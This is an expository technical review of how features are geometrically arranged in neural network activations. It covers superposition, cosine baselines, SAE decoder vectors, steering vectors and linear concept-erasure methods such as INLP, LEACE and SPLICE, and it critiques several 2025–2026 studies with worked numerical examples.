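Training against attacks changes which features a toy network stores. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) trained networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions, partly on inputs that an attacker had altered slightly to increase the network's error. These networks stored fewer features than networks trained only on unaltered inputs. In one experiment, 30 features were 30 times as strong as the other 70, and the networks stored exactly those 30, which is still too many for all of them to be orthogonal in 20 dimensions.

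Elimadi's experiments show that attacks reduce the number of stored features, but they don't establish the angles between those that remain. The paper reports that each remaining feature's interferences sum to about −1, and interprets this as a sign of antipodal pairs. Features arranged in a triangle (two cosines of −0.5) or a tetrahedron (three cosines of −1/3) would give the same sum. The formula as printed also sums over the 20 dimensions rather than the 100 features.

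A network may also arrange vectors to suit a calculation. Prieto and colleagues trained one to add whole numbers modulo 113, keeping only the remainder after division by 113. Each pair of numbers appeared only once in the data, so no numbers tended to occur together. The network still arranged their vectors in circles, because it used the sines and cosines of angles to do the addition. Keeping only the directions for the sines and cosines left its accuracy at 94%, while removing those directions reduced it to 3%.

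A circle of months and a circle of numbers can therefore look alike but have different causes. To distinguish the causes, Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether the arrangement matches how often the features occur together in the data.

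## What angles have been measured in language models?

To measure angles in a language model, researchers first have to estimate the features' vectors, and different methods estimate different ones.

| Method | What it estimates | What can distort the angles |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in mean activations between two sets of texts | Representation vectors | Other properties that differ between the sets |
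| Weights of a trained classifier | Probe vectors | Corrections for overlapping features |
| SAE decoder vectors | Representation vectors, as the SAE has learned them | The SAE's size and sparsity |
| SAE encoder vectors | Probe vectors, as the SAE has learned them | The SAE's size and sparsity |
| Input vectors of tokens | What each token adds before the first layer | An offset that all tokens share |
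| Output vectors of tokens | Probes on the final activation vector | An offset that all tokens share |

The researcher must also decide whether to subtract a mean before computing cosines. Without this step, vectors estimated from activations can overlap heavily because the activations themselves do.

A measured cosine needs a baseline, usually $1/\sqrt{d}$, the typical cosine between random directions in $d$ dimensions. This is 0.018 for 3,072 dimensions and 0.011 for 8,192. It can be too low for real feature vectors, which may have most of their length in a small fraction of their coordinates. *From Stories to Features* (2026) estimated vectors for 1,036 concepts from stories and found that, at middle layers, a typical vector has an effective number of coordinates in the hundreds. If two vectors were concentrated on the same 300 coordinates and had independent random signs, their typical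 cosine would be $1/\sqrt{300}$, or 0.058. The median cosine between the vector for warmth versus coldness and the other 1,035 was 0.163, which is about ten times the usual baseline for 4,096 dimensions but less than three times the 300-coordinate baseline.

Estimation noise has the opposite effect and makes overlapping vectors look more orthogonal. Suppose that, for each of two concepts, the vectors estimated from two independent halves of the data have a cosine of 0.8. A true cosine of 0.5 between the concepts will then be measured as about 0.4. *From Stories to Features* ran this split-half check with 500 stories per half for each end of a concept. For every concept in three models, the distance to the nearest other concept was more than 2.4 times the estimated noise, so even close neighbours were distinguishable.

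### Do the angles match human associations?

People who rate words as beautiful also tend to rate them as good. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) tested whether the angles between directions in a model follow such associations. They used a survey in which 1,750 Americans rated 360 words on scales such as soft–hard and beautiful–ugly, with about 24 ratings for each word on each scale. They compared 32 of these scales with directions in Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 70B.

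They computed each word's vector by averaging the model's activations over four short prompts, such as one asking the model to describe the word's associations. For each scale, they took ten pairs of antonyms, subtracted one word's vector from the other's in each pair, and averaged the ten differences. The result, which they call a semantic axis, is a difference in means, so it estimates a representation vector.

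The positions of the 360 words along each axis correlated with the human ratings, with correlations above 0.8 for the best scales and above 0.3 for the worst. The cosines between axes closely followed the correlations between the corresponding scales in the survey. Two Qwen3 models gave similar results.

Kozlowski and Boutyline also measured how much of the axes' variation lies along a few directions. If the 32 axes were orthogonal, any three directions would account for at most 9.4% of the variation. The top three accounted for more than 45% in the 3B model and more than 33% in the 70B model. If the axes all have equal weight, these shares imply a root-mean-square cosine between axes of at least 0.22 in the 3B model and 0.15 in the 70B model. Both are more than ten times the random baseline.

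This is good evidence that the axes overlap, but weaker evidence that the features do. Suppose beauty and softness have orthogonal representation vectors of length 1. If the "beautiful" words are also half a unit softer than the "ugly" ones, the beauty axis is $(1, 0.5)$. If the "soft" words are half a unit more beautiful than the "hard" ones, the softness axis is $(0.5, 1)$. The cosine between the axes is then 0.8, even though the features are orthogonal. Human ratings would also predict this cosine, because people would rate the beautiful words as softer.

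A steering experiment shows that the overlap affects the model's answers. Kozlowski and Boutyline asked the model which of two antonyms it associated with a word, and added an unrelated axis to the activations at that word's position. For example, steering "piano" toward beautiful should make the model more likely to call it soft. These side effects grew with the cosine between the two axes. In the 70B model, the side effects were much smaller, but so was the effect of steering on the intended scale.

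The side effects would be zero if later layers read softness with a probe that ignored the beauty axis, so they show that the axes interfere. Cosines alone can't establish this. But the side effects don't show whether the features overlap or the axes mix features, because adding the mixed axis $(1, 0.5)$ adds some softness directly. The model might also infer softness from beauty, as a person might.

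Kozlowski and Boutyline suggest that models use overlap between important features to encode relations and share information, rather than keeping those features orthogonal. Their results fit this view, but they come from 32 scales that psychologists chose for describing attitudes, which are not a random sample of a model's features.

### Angles and co-occurrence

*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) compared the angles between emotion vectors in a Gemma model with how the vectors activate together on human-written text. It computed each vector's inner product with the activations at many tokens and correlated these inner products for each of the 14,535 pairs of emotions. The correlations closely matched the cosines between the vectors ($r = 0.907$). The exceptions included emotions with similar vectors that tend to appear one at a time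 in text.

Part of this match is automatic. For two vectors $a_i$ and $a_j$, the correlation between their readings is

$$\frac{a_i^\top \Sigma_h a_j}{\sqrt{(a_i^\top \Sigma_h a_i)(a_j^\top \Sigma_h a_j)}},$$

where $\Sigma_h$ is the covariance matrix of the activations. If the activations vary equally in every direction, this is exactly the cosine, whatever the text is about. An independent test would need someone other than the model to label which emotions each passage contains. The human survey avoids this problem because its ratings don't come from the model.

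*When Language Representations Interact* (2026) measures output vectors in Qwen-3-4B under the causal inner product. It reports that most pairs of language-pair concepts with no language in common are nearly orthogonal, and that the remaining overlap follows how closely the languages are related. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) reproduces the approximate orthogonality of hierarchical concepts in output vectors with a model built only from word co-occurrence.

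### Days, months and character counts

Some groups of features overlap in a regular pattern. Engels and colleagues searched for these groups by clustering SAE decoder vectors that had high cosine similarity to each other. They then reconstructed the activations from one cluster at a time and looked at the shapes the points formed. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century formed circles in separate clusters. They also found circles of days and months in Mistral 7B.

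If seven days are evenly spaced around a circle, neighbouring days have a cosine of 0.62. In the SAE reconstructions, however, the clearest circle usually lay in the second and third principal components. The first was a shared "intensity" direction, so the whole shape was closer to a cone. The angles between days therefore depend on whether the vectors are centred. If the shared part is as long as the circle's radius, Monday and Thursday are nearly orthogonal before centring (cosine 0.05) and nearly opposite after it (−0.90).

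Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circles by asking questions such as which day is two days from Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29. On the equivalent questions about months, they answered 125 and 143 of 144 correctly. The researchers then moved the activations to another day's point on the circle and replaced the part of each activation outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the layer's whole activation vector.

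Mistral 7B also places intermediate times between the days. For example, "very early on Monday" lies closer to Sunday than "very late on Monday" does. Engels and colleagues therefore treat the week as one two-dimensional feature and expect only whole features like this to be nearly orthogonal to each other. Their clustering can't test that expectation, because it puts decoder vectors in different clusters when their cosine similarity is low.

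In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found a larger family of overlapping directions while studying how Claude 3.5 Haiku places line breaks in fixed-width text. The model has to count the characters in the current line, although it receives text as tokens.

The model's average activations for each value of this count, from 1 to 150, formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions accounted for 95% of their variance. A single linear probe still predicted the count very well ($R^2 = 0.985$), even though the averages did not lie along one direction. Ten features from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that covers several layers, described the curve well. Each feature was active over a range of counts, and about two were active at a time.

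Neighbouring counts have similar vectors. As the difference between two counts grows, the cosine between their vectors falls below zero and then becomes positive again. Gurnee and colleagues call this pattern ringing. They found it in the average activations, the weights of trained probes and the decoder vectors, so the overlap is not specific to one way of estimating the vectors. They also produced ringing by compressing 150 vectors, each similar only to its neighbours, into five dimensions as faithfully as possible.

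Removing the six-dimensional subspace greatly increased the model's errors only where the next token was a line break. Replacing one count's average with another's changed where the model broke the line. These experiments show that the model uses the overlapping directions.

The model also compares the current count with the line width. In the activations, the cosine between the probes for these two quantities never exceeds about 0.25. After one attention head multiplies the probes by its query and key matrices, their cosine reaches almost 1 when the count is slightly below the width. It would be hard to predict from the original angle how strongly the head relates the two quantities.

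Near the end of the model, two other quantities are nearly orthogonal: the number of characters left in the line, $r$, and the length of the next word, $\ell$. The model has to compute whether $r - \ell$ is negative. Gurnee and colleagues explain that the orthogonal arrangement lets a flat boundary separate the two cases. On real text, a boundary they estimated from averages had an AUC of 0.91 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

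Such a boundary doesn't require orthogonality. In a simplified version with $h = r a_1 + \ell a_2$, probes can recover $r$ and $\ell$ exactly if the unit vectors $a_1$ and $a_2$ are at any angle other than 0 or 180 degrees, and the difference between the probes gives $r - \ell$. If the vectors have cosine $\rho$, independent noise in the coordinates of $h$ gives this estimate of $r - \ell$ a variance proportional to $2/(1-\rho)$. Nearly opposite vectors would make the decision less noisy than orthogonal ones, but make each quantity harder to read on its own.

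### Near-orthogonal tokens

Guha measured the cosines between all pairs of input vectors in each of 45 models, and took the mean plus two standard deviations as the model's tolerance for overlap. This value is below 0.1 in 31 of the models and above 0.2 in the other 14. Most of those 14 use the same vectors for input and output.

For Llama 2 7B, which has 4,096 dimensions, the value is 0.0645, compared with 0.031 for random vectors. Most pairs of tokens are therefore nearly orthogonal but overlap somewhat more than random vectors would. The pairs with the largest cosines are often variants of one word, such as "cat" and "cats".

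To turn this tolerance into a capacity, Guha used an optimiser to spread up to 32,000 vectors as far apart as possible and fitted a formula to the results. In its simpler form, the number of directions with no cosine above $\varepsilon$ is at most

$$d\,e^{d\varepsilon^2/1.293}.$$

A formula with four fitted constants gives about 40 million directions for Llama 2 7B. A simpler version also fits the optimised vectors well but gives about 2 billion. The estimates are very sensitive to $\varepsilon$. With 8,192 dimensions, raising $\varepsilon$ from 0.05 to 0.09 increases the estimate from 240 million directions to 200 trillion.

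A more basic problem with the conversion is that the formula requires every pair to have a cosine below $\varepsilon$, but many token pairs have cosines above the mean plus two standard deviations. If the cosines follow a normal distribution, about 2% of pairs do, or more than ten million for a vocabulary of 32,000. Guha argues that trained vectors must be packed far more efficiently than random ones, because a formula for random vectors allows only 277 directions at $\varepsilon = 0.0645$. But any number of random vectors would meet the looser condition that the token vectors meet. The measured cosines therefore don't show efficient packing or give an upper bound on capacity.

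Guha presents the link between token vectors and features in later layers as an untested hypothesis. Other measurements on the same models suggest that the link is weak. The value for Llama 3.1 70B's token vectors is 0.044, one of the lowest, but the semantic axes halfway through that model have a root-mean-square cosine of at least 0.15. The value for Qwen3-8B's token vectors is 0.060, but Holmström and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.99 between that model's activation vectors.

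Neither comparison refutes the hypothesis, because most pairs of tokens are unrelated, whereas many of the semantic scales are related, and activation vectors are sums of many features. But they show that token vectors can be nearly orthogonal even when there are large overlaps later in the model. Guha also found that a token's input and output vectors are largely orthogonal in models that learn them separately, so a model doesn't simply preserve its input geometry through to the last layer.

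### Near-orthogonal features and subspaces

SAE decoder vectors come closer to measuring features in middle layers, but the angles between them depend on the SAE. Peng and colleagues looked at features for words that begin with "a" followed by various second letters. Among 22 decoder vectors, the median cosine was 0.14 in an SAE with 32,768 features and 0.008 in one with 131,072. The larger SAE also allowed twice as many features to be active at once, so size may not be the only cause of the difference.

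Related SAE features can overlap more than random ones and still be nearly orthogonal. *A Universal Vibe?* (2026) studied features that respond to informal language in several languages. At one layer, their average cosine was 0.065 (an angle of about 86 degrees), compared with 0.0007 for randomly chosen features. This comparison exaggerates the difference because positive and negative cosines between random features cancel in the average.

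Angles between decoder vectors also don't show which features occur together. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) proves that decoder similarity and co-activation can vary independently, even if the SAE reconstructs the activations exactly. A latent's decoder vector can match a feature's direction even though the latent almost never activates (*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, 2026). A high cosine similarity between decoder vectors also doesn't show that one feature affects another (*Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, 2026).

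An overlap can look small or large depending on the baseline. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026) represents each concept by the ten-dimensional subspace that best describes its activations, and measures overlap as the average squared cosine between two subspaces. The overlap was about 0.19 for sentiment and politics, 0.20 for politics and depression, and 0.34 for sentiment and depression. The paper calls these overlaps low, since identical subspaces would score 1. But two random ten-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional layer would score about 0.0024. If the activations weren't centred, a shared mean direction could account for up to 0.1 of each score.

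### Does overlap predict errors?

If a model reads overlapping features less reliably, it should make more mistakes when it has to combine them. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, tested this by predicting which combinations of concepts a model would fail on, without running it on those combinations. They agree with Garg and colleagues that a suitable decoder can recover overlapping features, but argue that a real model's decoder is imperfect.

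Their argument for linear decoders is that an error $\Delta b_i$ in a probe adds $\Delta b_i \cdot h$ to its reading. This is at most the length of $\Delta b_i$ times the length of $h$, and aligned features make $h$ longer. For two unit vectors with cosine $c$ and feature values of 1, the length of $h$ is $\sqrt{2+2c}$, so going from orthogonal to parallel vectors raises the limit on the error by only 41%. Vectors pointing in opposite directions lower it. Noise gives a stronger reason to expect errors, because cancelling the overlap between two features amplifies it in proportion to $1/\sqrt{1-c^2}$.

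Lu and colleagues use a measure called compositional interference. For each vector involved in a task, they sum its absolute cosines with the others and divide by the number of vectors. The measure is the largest of these values. For two vectors, it is half the absolute cosine. Because the cosines are absolute, opposite vectors count as interfering as much as parallel ones. The measure doesn't include probe vectors, so it measures overlap between estimated representation vectors rather than interference as defined by $b_i \cdot a_j$.

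They first trained small transformers on SCAN, an artificial task in which a model translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. The models had 8 to 64 dimensions and saw between 4% and 80% of the possible commands in training. They estimated each word's vector by averaging activations over the commands that contained the word. Commands whose word vectors overlapped more were usually harder for the models, except for models that made almost no errors.

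They then tested language models on two-step questions, such as the birth year of the author of *1984*, keeping only questions where the model could answer each step on its own. They compared the last activation vectors from the two single-step questions. For facts in ten other languages, they compared the activation vector for the English version of a question with a subspace estimated from ordinary text in that language.

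The table shows how well overlap predicted failures. The ranking score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when failures come earlier in a ranking from most to least overlap. The average score for a random ranking would equal the model's failure rate.

| Task and model | Correlation between overlap and a correct answer | Ranking score | Score of a random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
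| SCAN, 12 dimensions, 4% of commands | −0.28 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| Two-step questions, Llama-3.2-3B | −0.21 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Two-step questions, OLMo-7B | −0.15 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Two-step questions, Qwen2.5-14B | −0.21 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Facts in Dutch, Llama-3.2-3B | −0.29 | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Facts in Chinese, Llama-3.2-3B | −0.08 | 0.65 | 0.59 |

The SCAN row shows the strongest SCAN result. Of the ten languages, Dutch had the strongest correlation and Chinese the weakest. In two further models, overlap ranked failures better than chance in 19 of 20 combinations of model and language. The exception was Chinese in Qwen2.5-14B, which may recall some facts directly in Chinese.

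Overlap thus has some predictive value, but a correlation of −0.21 accounts for only about 4% of the variation in whether an answer is correct. Lu and colleagues also report a correlation of about −0.86 for the two-step questions in Llama-3.2-3B, but they calculated it from averages over groups of questions, which hide most of the variation. Predictions for whole topics were less consistent. On held-out facts, the correlation between overlap and accuracy was significant in five of the ten languages, and it was slightly positive in Vietnamese.

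The result for two-step questions also depends on centring. Activations form clusters by type of question, and the researchers subtracted each cluster's mean before computing cosines. Without this step, the correlation in Llama-3.2-3B was +0.18 instead of −0.21. Within pairs of clusters, more overlap went with more errors even without centring, but differences between clusters reversed the overall trend. This is a good reason to centre, but it means a raw cosine can't serve as a general warning of errors.

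### Does overlap cause the errors?

The overlap may not cause the errors, since a model that has learned two concepts poorly might fail both to separate their vectors and to combine the concepts. The vectors for the two-step questions are also whole activation vectors, so those for "author of *1984*" and "birth year of George Orwell" could have a high cosine because they share features, even if all the model's features are orthogonal to each other.

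Lu and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations in SCAN, where they had all the training data. The pattern generally held among commands with the same number of concepts. In 11 of 13 settings, overlap also correlated more strongly with correctness than did either the frequency of the concepts or how often they occurred together.

The most informative control used 75 models that differed only in their random seeds. For each model, the ranking based on its own overlaps was compared with the 74 rankings based on the other models' overlaps. From 1 (worst) to 75 (best), a model's own ranking placed 42nd on average, compared with 38th by chance. This difference is small but statistically significant, so the overlaps contain some information about the particular model. Most of the predictive power seems to come from what the models share, such as the task and the training data.

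A causal test would change how much two concepts overlap while keeping the rest of the model the same. The result would still depend on what happens to the weights that read those concepts. Changing the cosines in Cain's image classifiers left every prediction the same, including the wrong ones, because the next layer's weights compensated. An angle between representation vectors can therefore cause errors only if later layers fail to compensate for it. Measuring that requires both the model's own probe vectors and its representation vectors, but Lu and colleagues estimated only the representation vectors.

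## What goes wrong when orthogonality is assumed in practice?

Researchers use feature directions both to study models and to change them. They add a vector to strengthen a feature, project a direction out of the activations to erase one, and train SAEs to find features nobody has named. If all features were orthogonal and each had a single direction, researchers could use that direction for all of these tasks. When features overlap, they have to choose between the representation vector and the probe vector, and the wrong choice changes other features too.

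### Steering with overlapping features

Braun says that two features can change independently only if their directions are orthogonal. Strongly overlapping features are a good test of this. Suppose the representation vectors for "Christmas" and "December" have length 1 and a cosine of 0.9, and the model reads both features with the dual vectors:

$$a_1 = (1, 0), \quad a_2 = (0.9, 0.436), \quad b_1 = (1, -2.065), \quad b_2 = (0, 2.294).$$

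Adding $a_1$ to the activation vector raises the Christmas reading by 1. It doesn't change the December reading, because $b_2 \cdot a_1 = 0$. The features can therefore change independently, although their representation vectors are only 26 degrees apart.

Adding $b_1$ raises the Christmas reading by 5.3 but also lowers the December reading by 4.7. A researcher could make this mistake by training a classifier to detect texts about Christmas and then steering with its weights. Using a smaller multiple of $b_1$ doesn't help, because the December reading still falls by 0.9 for every unit the Christmas reading rises.

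Making the steering vector orthogonal to $a_2$ causes the same problem. A researcher worried about the overlap might subtract the projection of $a_1$ onto $a_2$ and steer with $a_1 - 0.9a_2$. This vector, which is a multiple of $b_1$, adds one unit of Christmas and removes 0.9 units of December.

The subtraction would be right if the model read December along $a_2$ itself. But it would then misread ordinary text, because every text about Christmas would seem to contain 0.9 units of December. Adding $\alpha a_i$ changes the reading of feature $j$ by $\alpha (b_j \cdot a_i)$, which is $\alpha$ times the interference in ordinary readings. If a model can read its features within a tolerance $\varepsilon$, adding one unit of $a_i$ moves every other reading by less than $\varepsilon$, but adding ten units can move them ten times as far. This may be one reason strong steering degrades a model's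 writing, a problem Braun also mentions.

Braun cites earlier work in which steering a model toward positive sentiment also made it refuse fewer harmful requests, and attributes this to non-orthogonal features. But as with the beauty and softness axes in Llama, the steering vector might have mixed two orthogonal features, or sentiment might have affected refusal through computation in later layers.

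### Erasing one of two features

A researcher could erase Christmas from $h = z_1 a_1 + z_2 a_2$ by projecting out the representation vector, projecting out the probe vector, or using both. The table shows the original probes' outputs after each method.

| Subtracted from $h$ | Christmas reading | December reading |
|---|---|---|
| $a_1 (a_1 \cdot h)$ | $-0.9z_2$ | $z_2$ |
| $b_1 (b_1 \cdot h)/\lVert b_1\rVert^2$ | $0$ | $z_2 + 0.9z_1$ |
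| $a_1 (b_1 \cdot h)$ | $0$ | $z_2$ |

Projecting out $a_1$ removes Christmas, since $z_1$ no longer affects either reading, but it also removes the part of $a_2$ that lies along $a_1$. A text set in December now seems to contain a negative amount of Christmas, which may affect later layers.

Projecting out $b_1$ makes the Christmas reading zero but moves information about Christmas into the December reading. If the two features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the new December reading has a correlation of 0.67 with the Christmas feature. A newly trained classifier could therefore still detect Christmas, even though the old probe reads zero.

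The last row is an oblique projection. It uses the probe to measure how much Christmas the activation vector contains, then subtracts that amount of the representation vector. This leaves exactly $z_2 a_2$. If the representation vectors were orthogonal, $b_1$ would equal $a_1$ and all three methods would give the same result.

### Erasers that use both vectors

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), an early erasure method, works like the second row. It trains a linear classifier, projects out the classifier's weight vector, and repeats until no linear classifier can detect the concept (Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025, *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*). In the example, the first round leaves $(z_2 + 0.9z_1)a_2$, which lies along a single line. Christmas is still detectable along that line, so the second round deletes the line, which also removes December.

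*LEACE* (2023) introduces least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), which erases a concept in one step. The paper proves that no linear classifier can predict the concept better than a constant guess exactly when the average activation vector is the same for every class. For a yes-or-no concept $z$, this is equivalent to zero covariance between $z$ and every coordinate of the activation vector.

Let $c = \mathrm{Cov}(h, z)$, which points along the difference in class means. A linear eraser achieves zero covariance if and only if it sends $c$ to zero. This requirement fixes the direction to subtract but not the probe that determines how much of it to subtract. LEACE uses the probe that changes the activations least on average. For activations with mean zero, its formula simplifies to

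$$h' = h - c\,\frac{b \cdot h}{b \cdot c}, \qquad b = \Sigma_h^{-1} c.$$

Here $b$ is the least-squares probe and $c$ is its pattern, so LEACE is an oblique projection that uses an estimate of each vector. If the features are uncorrelated and there is no noise, $b$ is the dual vector, $c$ points along $a_1$, and the formula reduces to the one in the last row of the table.

LEACE also doesn't require choosing an inner product. The same eraser minimises the average squared change whichever inner product we use to measure length. If we rewrite the activations in new coordinates and apply LEACE there, we get the same edit expressed in those coordinates. Projecting out $a_1$ orthogonally can give a different edit when the coordinates change.

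*MidSteer* (2026) proves that deleting a concept with a steering vector is equivalent to LEACE if the activations have mean zero, equal variance in every direction and no correlations. In that case $\Sigma_h$ is the identity matrix, so $b = c$ and the projection is orthogonal. Activations in real language models are far from meeting these conditions because they lie in narrow cones and have dominant directions.

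### How much does the choice of eraser matter?

*LEACE* compares its method with INLP by using each to erase part of speech, which has 18 categories, from the activations of BERT, an early language model. LEACE removed 17 dimensions. INLP removed 360 over 20 rounds, and a linear classifier could still predict the part of speech better than by always guessing the most common one.

The two methods also gave different results for where BERT relies on parts of speech. Erasing parts of speech with INLP harmed BERT's predictions most at layer 6, while erasing them with LEACE had little effect until layer 8 and did the most harm at layer 11. INLP removed hundreds of dimensions, so much of the harm it did could have come from losing other information. A researcher who overlooked this might have concluded that BERT relies on parts of speech mainly in its middle layers.

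A second comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of orthogonality. Spectral attribute removal (SAL) removes the same directions as LEACE but uses an orthogonal projection, as in the first row of the earlier table. The researchers erased part-of-speech information before every layer of seven models and measured how well they predicted text. The table gives the loss for four of the models in bits per byte (lower is better). The last column gives the loss from predicting each token from its overall frequency alone.

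| Model | No erasure | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Erasing random subspaces of the same size barely changed the loss in these models. SAL made all four worse than a predictor that ignores context. Some loss is expected, because the models presumably need to know parts of speech. But both methods hide the concept from every linear classifier, so the extra loss under SAL probably comes from damage to other features. (The version of SAL in this test also lacked LEACE's correction for the activations' mean, so the angle of projection wasn't the only difference.)

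This damage matters because the later layers are not retrained after the erasure. Holsteg and colleagues prove that when a linear classifier is retrained after erasure without a penalty on its weights, its predictions depend only on which directions the eraser sends to zero. In the Christmas example, the orthogonal projection leaves $z_2(a_2 - 0.9a_1)$, and a new probe can read December from that perfectly. The false Christmas reading of $-0.9z_2$ affects only probes and layers that aren't retrained, including every later layer of a frozen model.

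### Orthogonal directions can carry dependent features

Suppose a model represents gender and "is a nurse" along orthogonal directions, and the two features have a correlation of 0.5 in the data. Projecting out the gender direction doesn't change the component along the nurse direction. A classifier can still use that component to predict gender, so the projection hasn't removed all the information about gender, even though the directions are orthogonal.

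With exact probes, LEACE instead sets the gender reading to zero and changes the nurse reading from $z_2$ to $z_2 - 0.5z_1$, which subtracts the part of the nurse feature that gender predicts. Preventing every linear classifier from detecting gender requires some change of this kind, whatever the angle between the gender and nurse directions.

Whether the change is desirable depends on the purpose. Someone who wants a hiring model to ignore gender may also want to remove indirect clues to it. But a test of what the model does with the gender feature should leave the nurse feature unchanged, which the plain projection $h - a_1(b_1 \cdot h)$ does.

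Holsteg and colleagues propose SPLICE, a method for hiding a concept while keeping information about a particular label. Like LEACE, it makes the concept's covariance with the activations zero, but it also keeps the label's covariance with them unchanged. In the example, with "is a nurse" as the label, SPLICE multiplies LEACE's nurse reading by 4/3 to restore the original covariance and sets the gender reading to half of the new nurse reading. The gender reading no longer predicts a person's gender, but a later layer with a fixed gender probe would still respond to it.

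Holsteg and colleagues show that LEACE and SPLICE agree only if the covariance vectors of the concept and the label are orthogonal after whitening. Orthogonality before whitening isn't enough. If probes can read both features exactly, the inner product of the whitened vectors equals the covariance of the two features. The vectors are then orthogonal when the features are uncorrelated in the data, which the angle between $a_1$ and $a_2$ doesn't determine.

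Removing correlation doesn't remove every kind of dependence. *LEACE* describes an experiment in which researchers erased gender from BERT's activations on short biographies, then used a classifier to predict each person's profession. Accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, while the typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier correctly identified a profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier to the erased activations raised accuracy to 78.1%, but it also raised the gap to 0.158. LEACE gives men and women the same average activation vector across all biographies, but their averages can still differ within a single profession, such as nursing.

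A non-linear classifier may also find information that LEACE leaves behind. *MANCE* (2026) points out that two classes with equal means can have different variances. For example, texts about Christmas might be as happy on average as other texts, but include more joyful and more miserable ones. A classifier could then detect Christmas from how extreme the mood is. MANCE's extended version therefore projects out the two directions in which the classes' variances differ most, then applies a further procedure to target the remaining non-linear information.

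### Later layers can make orthogonal features interact

Even if two features are orthogonal and statistically independent, changing one may alter the other's effect on the model's output. Suppose a neuron in the next layer computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1 + z_2 - 1)$, where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are 1 if the corresponding feature is present and 0 if not. The neuron is active only when both features are present. Adding the first feature's direction, $a_1$, to the activation of a text with neither feature leaves the neuron's output at 0, but adding it when the second feature is already present raises the output to 1. The effect of steering with $a_1$ therefore depends on $z_2$, even though each feature has its own axis and an exact probe.

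Normalisation also makes features interact, because it rescales each feature by an amount that depends on the rest of the activation vector. If we steer by adding a vector orthogonal to $h$ and of equal length, normalisation shrinks every feature in the original $h$ by 29%. A longer steering vector shrinks them more.

These interactions could make a steering vector work on some prompts and not on others, and Braun found that steering effects varied widely between prompts. The experiments used Llama 2-7B-Chat and 36 sets of questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Each steering vector was the average difference between activations for answers that matched a behaviour and answers that didn't, over 250 training questions. On 500 other questions per set, Braun measured how much steering raised the score of the matching answer relative to the other answer. Steering raised this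 relative score on average across the sets, but lowered it on about a third of individual questions, ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour.

Braun found that the best predictors of steering failures concerned each behaviour on its own, and doesn't attribute the failures to overlap between different behaviours. Steering was more reliable when the difference in activations between the two kinds of answer pointed in a similar direction for each question, and when the activations for the two kinds were well separated along the steering vector. Even for the behaviours that were easiest to steer, a typical individual difference was about twice as long as the average difference, which implies an angle of roughly 60 degrees between them. For the hardest behaviours, the ratio was above 4, which implies more than 75 degrees. Braun concludes that a single direction is often a poor approximation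 of a behaviour. Non-linear interactions in later layers might also contribute to the failures, but the two causes can't be separated using these measurements.

The same experiments show that vectors for one behaviour can be nearly orthogonal. Braun trained steering vectors with seven kinds of prompt, some of which included instructions, worked examples or the answer itself. Cosine similarities between vectors for the same behaviour ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. No kind of prompt was consistently better than the others, and behaviours that were easy to steer with one kind were usually easy to steer with the rest.

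Orthogonal steering vectors can promote the same behaviour because each only needs a positive inner product with the vector a later layer uses to read that behaviour. If that vector is $b = (1, 1)$, the orthogonal vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ raise the reading equally. However, Braun's vectors weren't interchangeable on individual questions, where their effects were much less correlated and sometimes opposite. Some also came from different points in the text, before or after the answer, where the model computes different things.

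### How sparse autoencoders handle related features

Researchers already have a feature in mind when they steer or erase, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has to find the features. Its training can produce overlapping vectors even when the features are orthogonal.

Suppose "US city" and "Detroit" have orthogonal representation vectors $f_1$ and $f_2$ of length 1. Texts that mention Detroit always mention a US city, so their activations contain $f_1 + f_2$. An ideal SAE would have one unit, or latent, for each feature and activate both on these texts. But SAE training favors activating few latents. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes feature absorption, a solution SAEs often learn that activates one latent instead of two. The city latent stays off when a text mentions Detroit, and the Detroit latent reconstructs both features by itself.

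| Latent | Encoder vector | Decoder vector |
|---|---|---|
| US city, except Detroit | $f_1 - f_2$ | $f_1$ |
| Detroit | $f_2$ | $f_1 + f_2$ |

Each encoder vector has an inner product of 1 with its own decoder vector and 0 with the other decoder vector, so the two sets are biorthogonal. The SAE reconstructs every activation vector exactly, with only one latent active at a time. Yet the cosine between its two decoder vectors is 0.71, as is the cosine between the city latent's encoder and decoder vectors. So even when the model's features are orthogonal, a latent's encoder and decoder vectors can differ because the encoder cancels interference between the SAE's own latents.

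The activations alone don't determine which description is correct. A model that represented "US city other than Detroit" and "Detroit" with overlapping vectors would produce the same activations. We need another reason to prefer "US city" and "Detroit" as separate features, such as evidence that later layers use the general feature.

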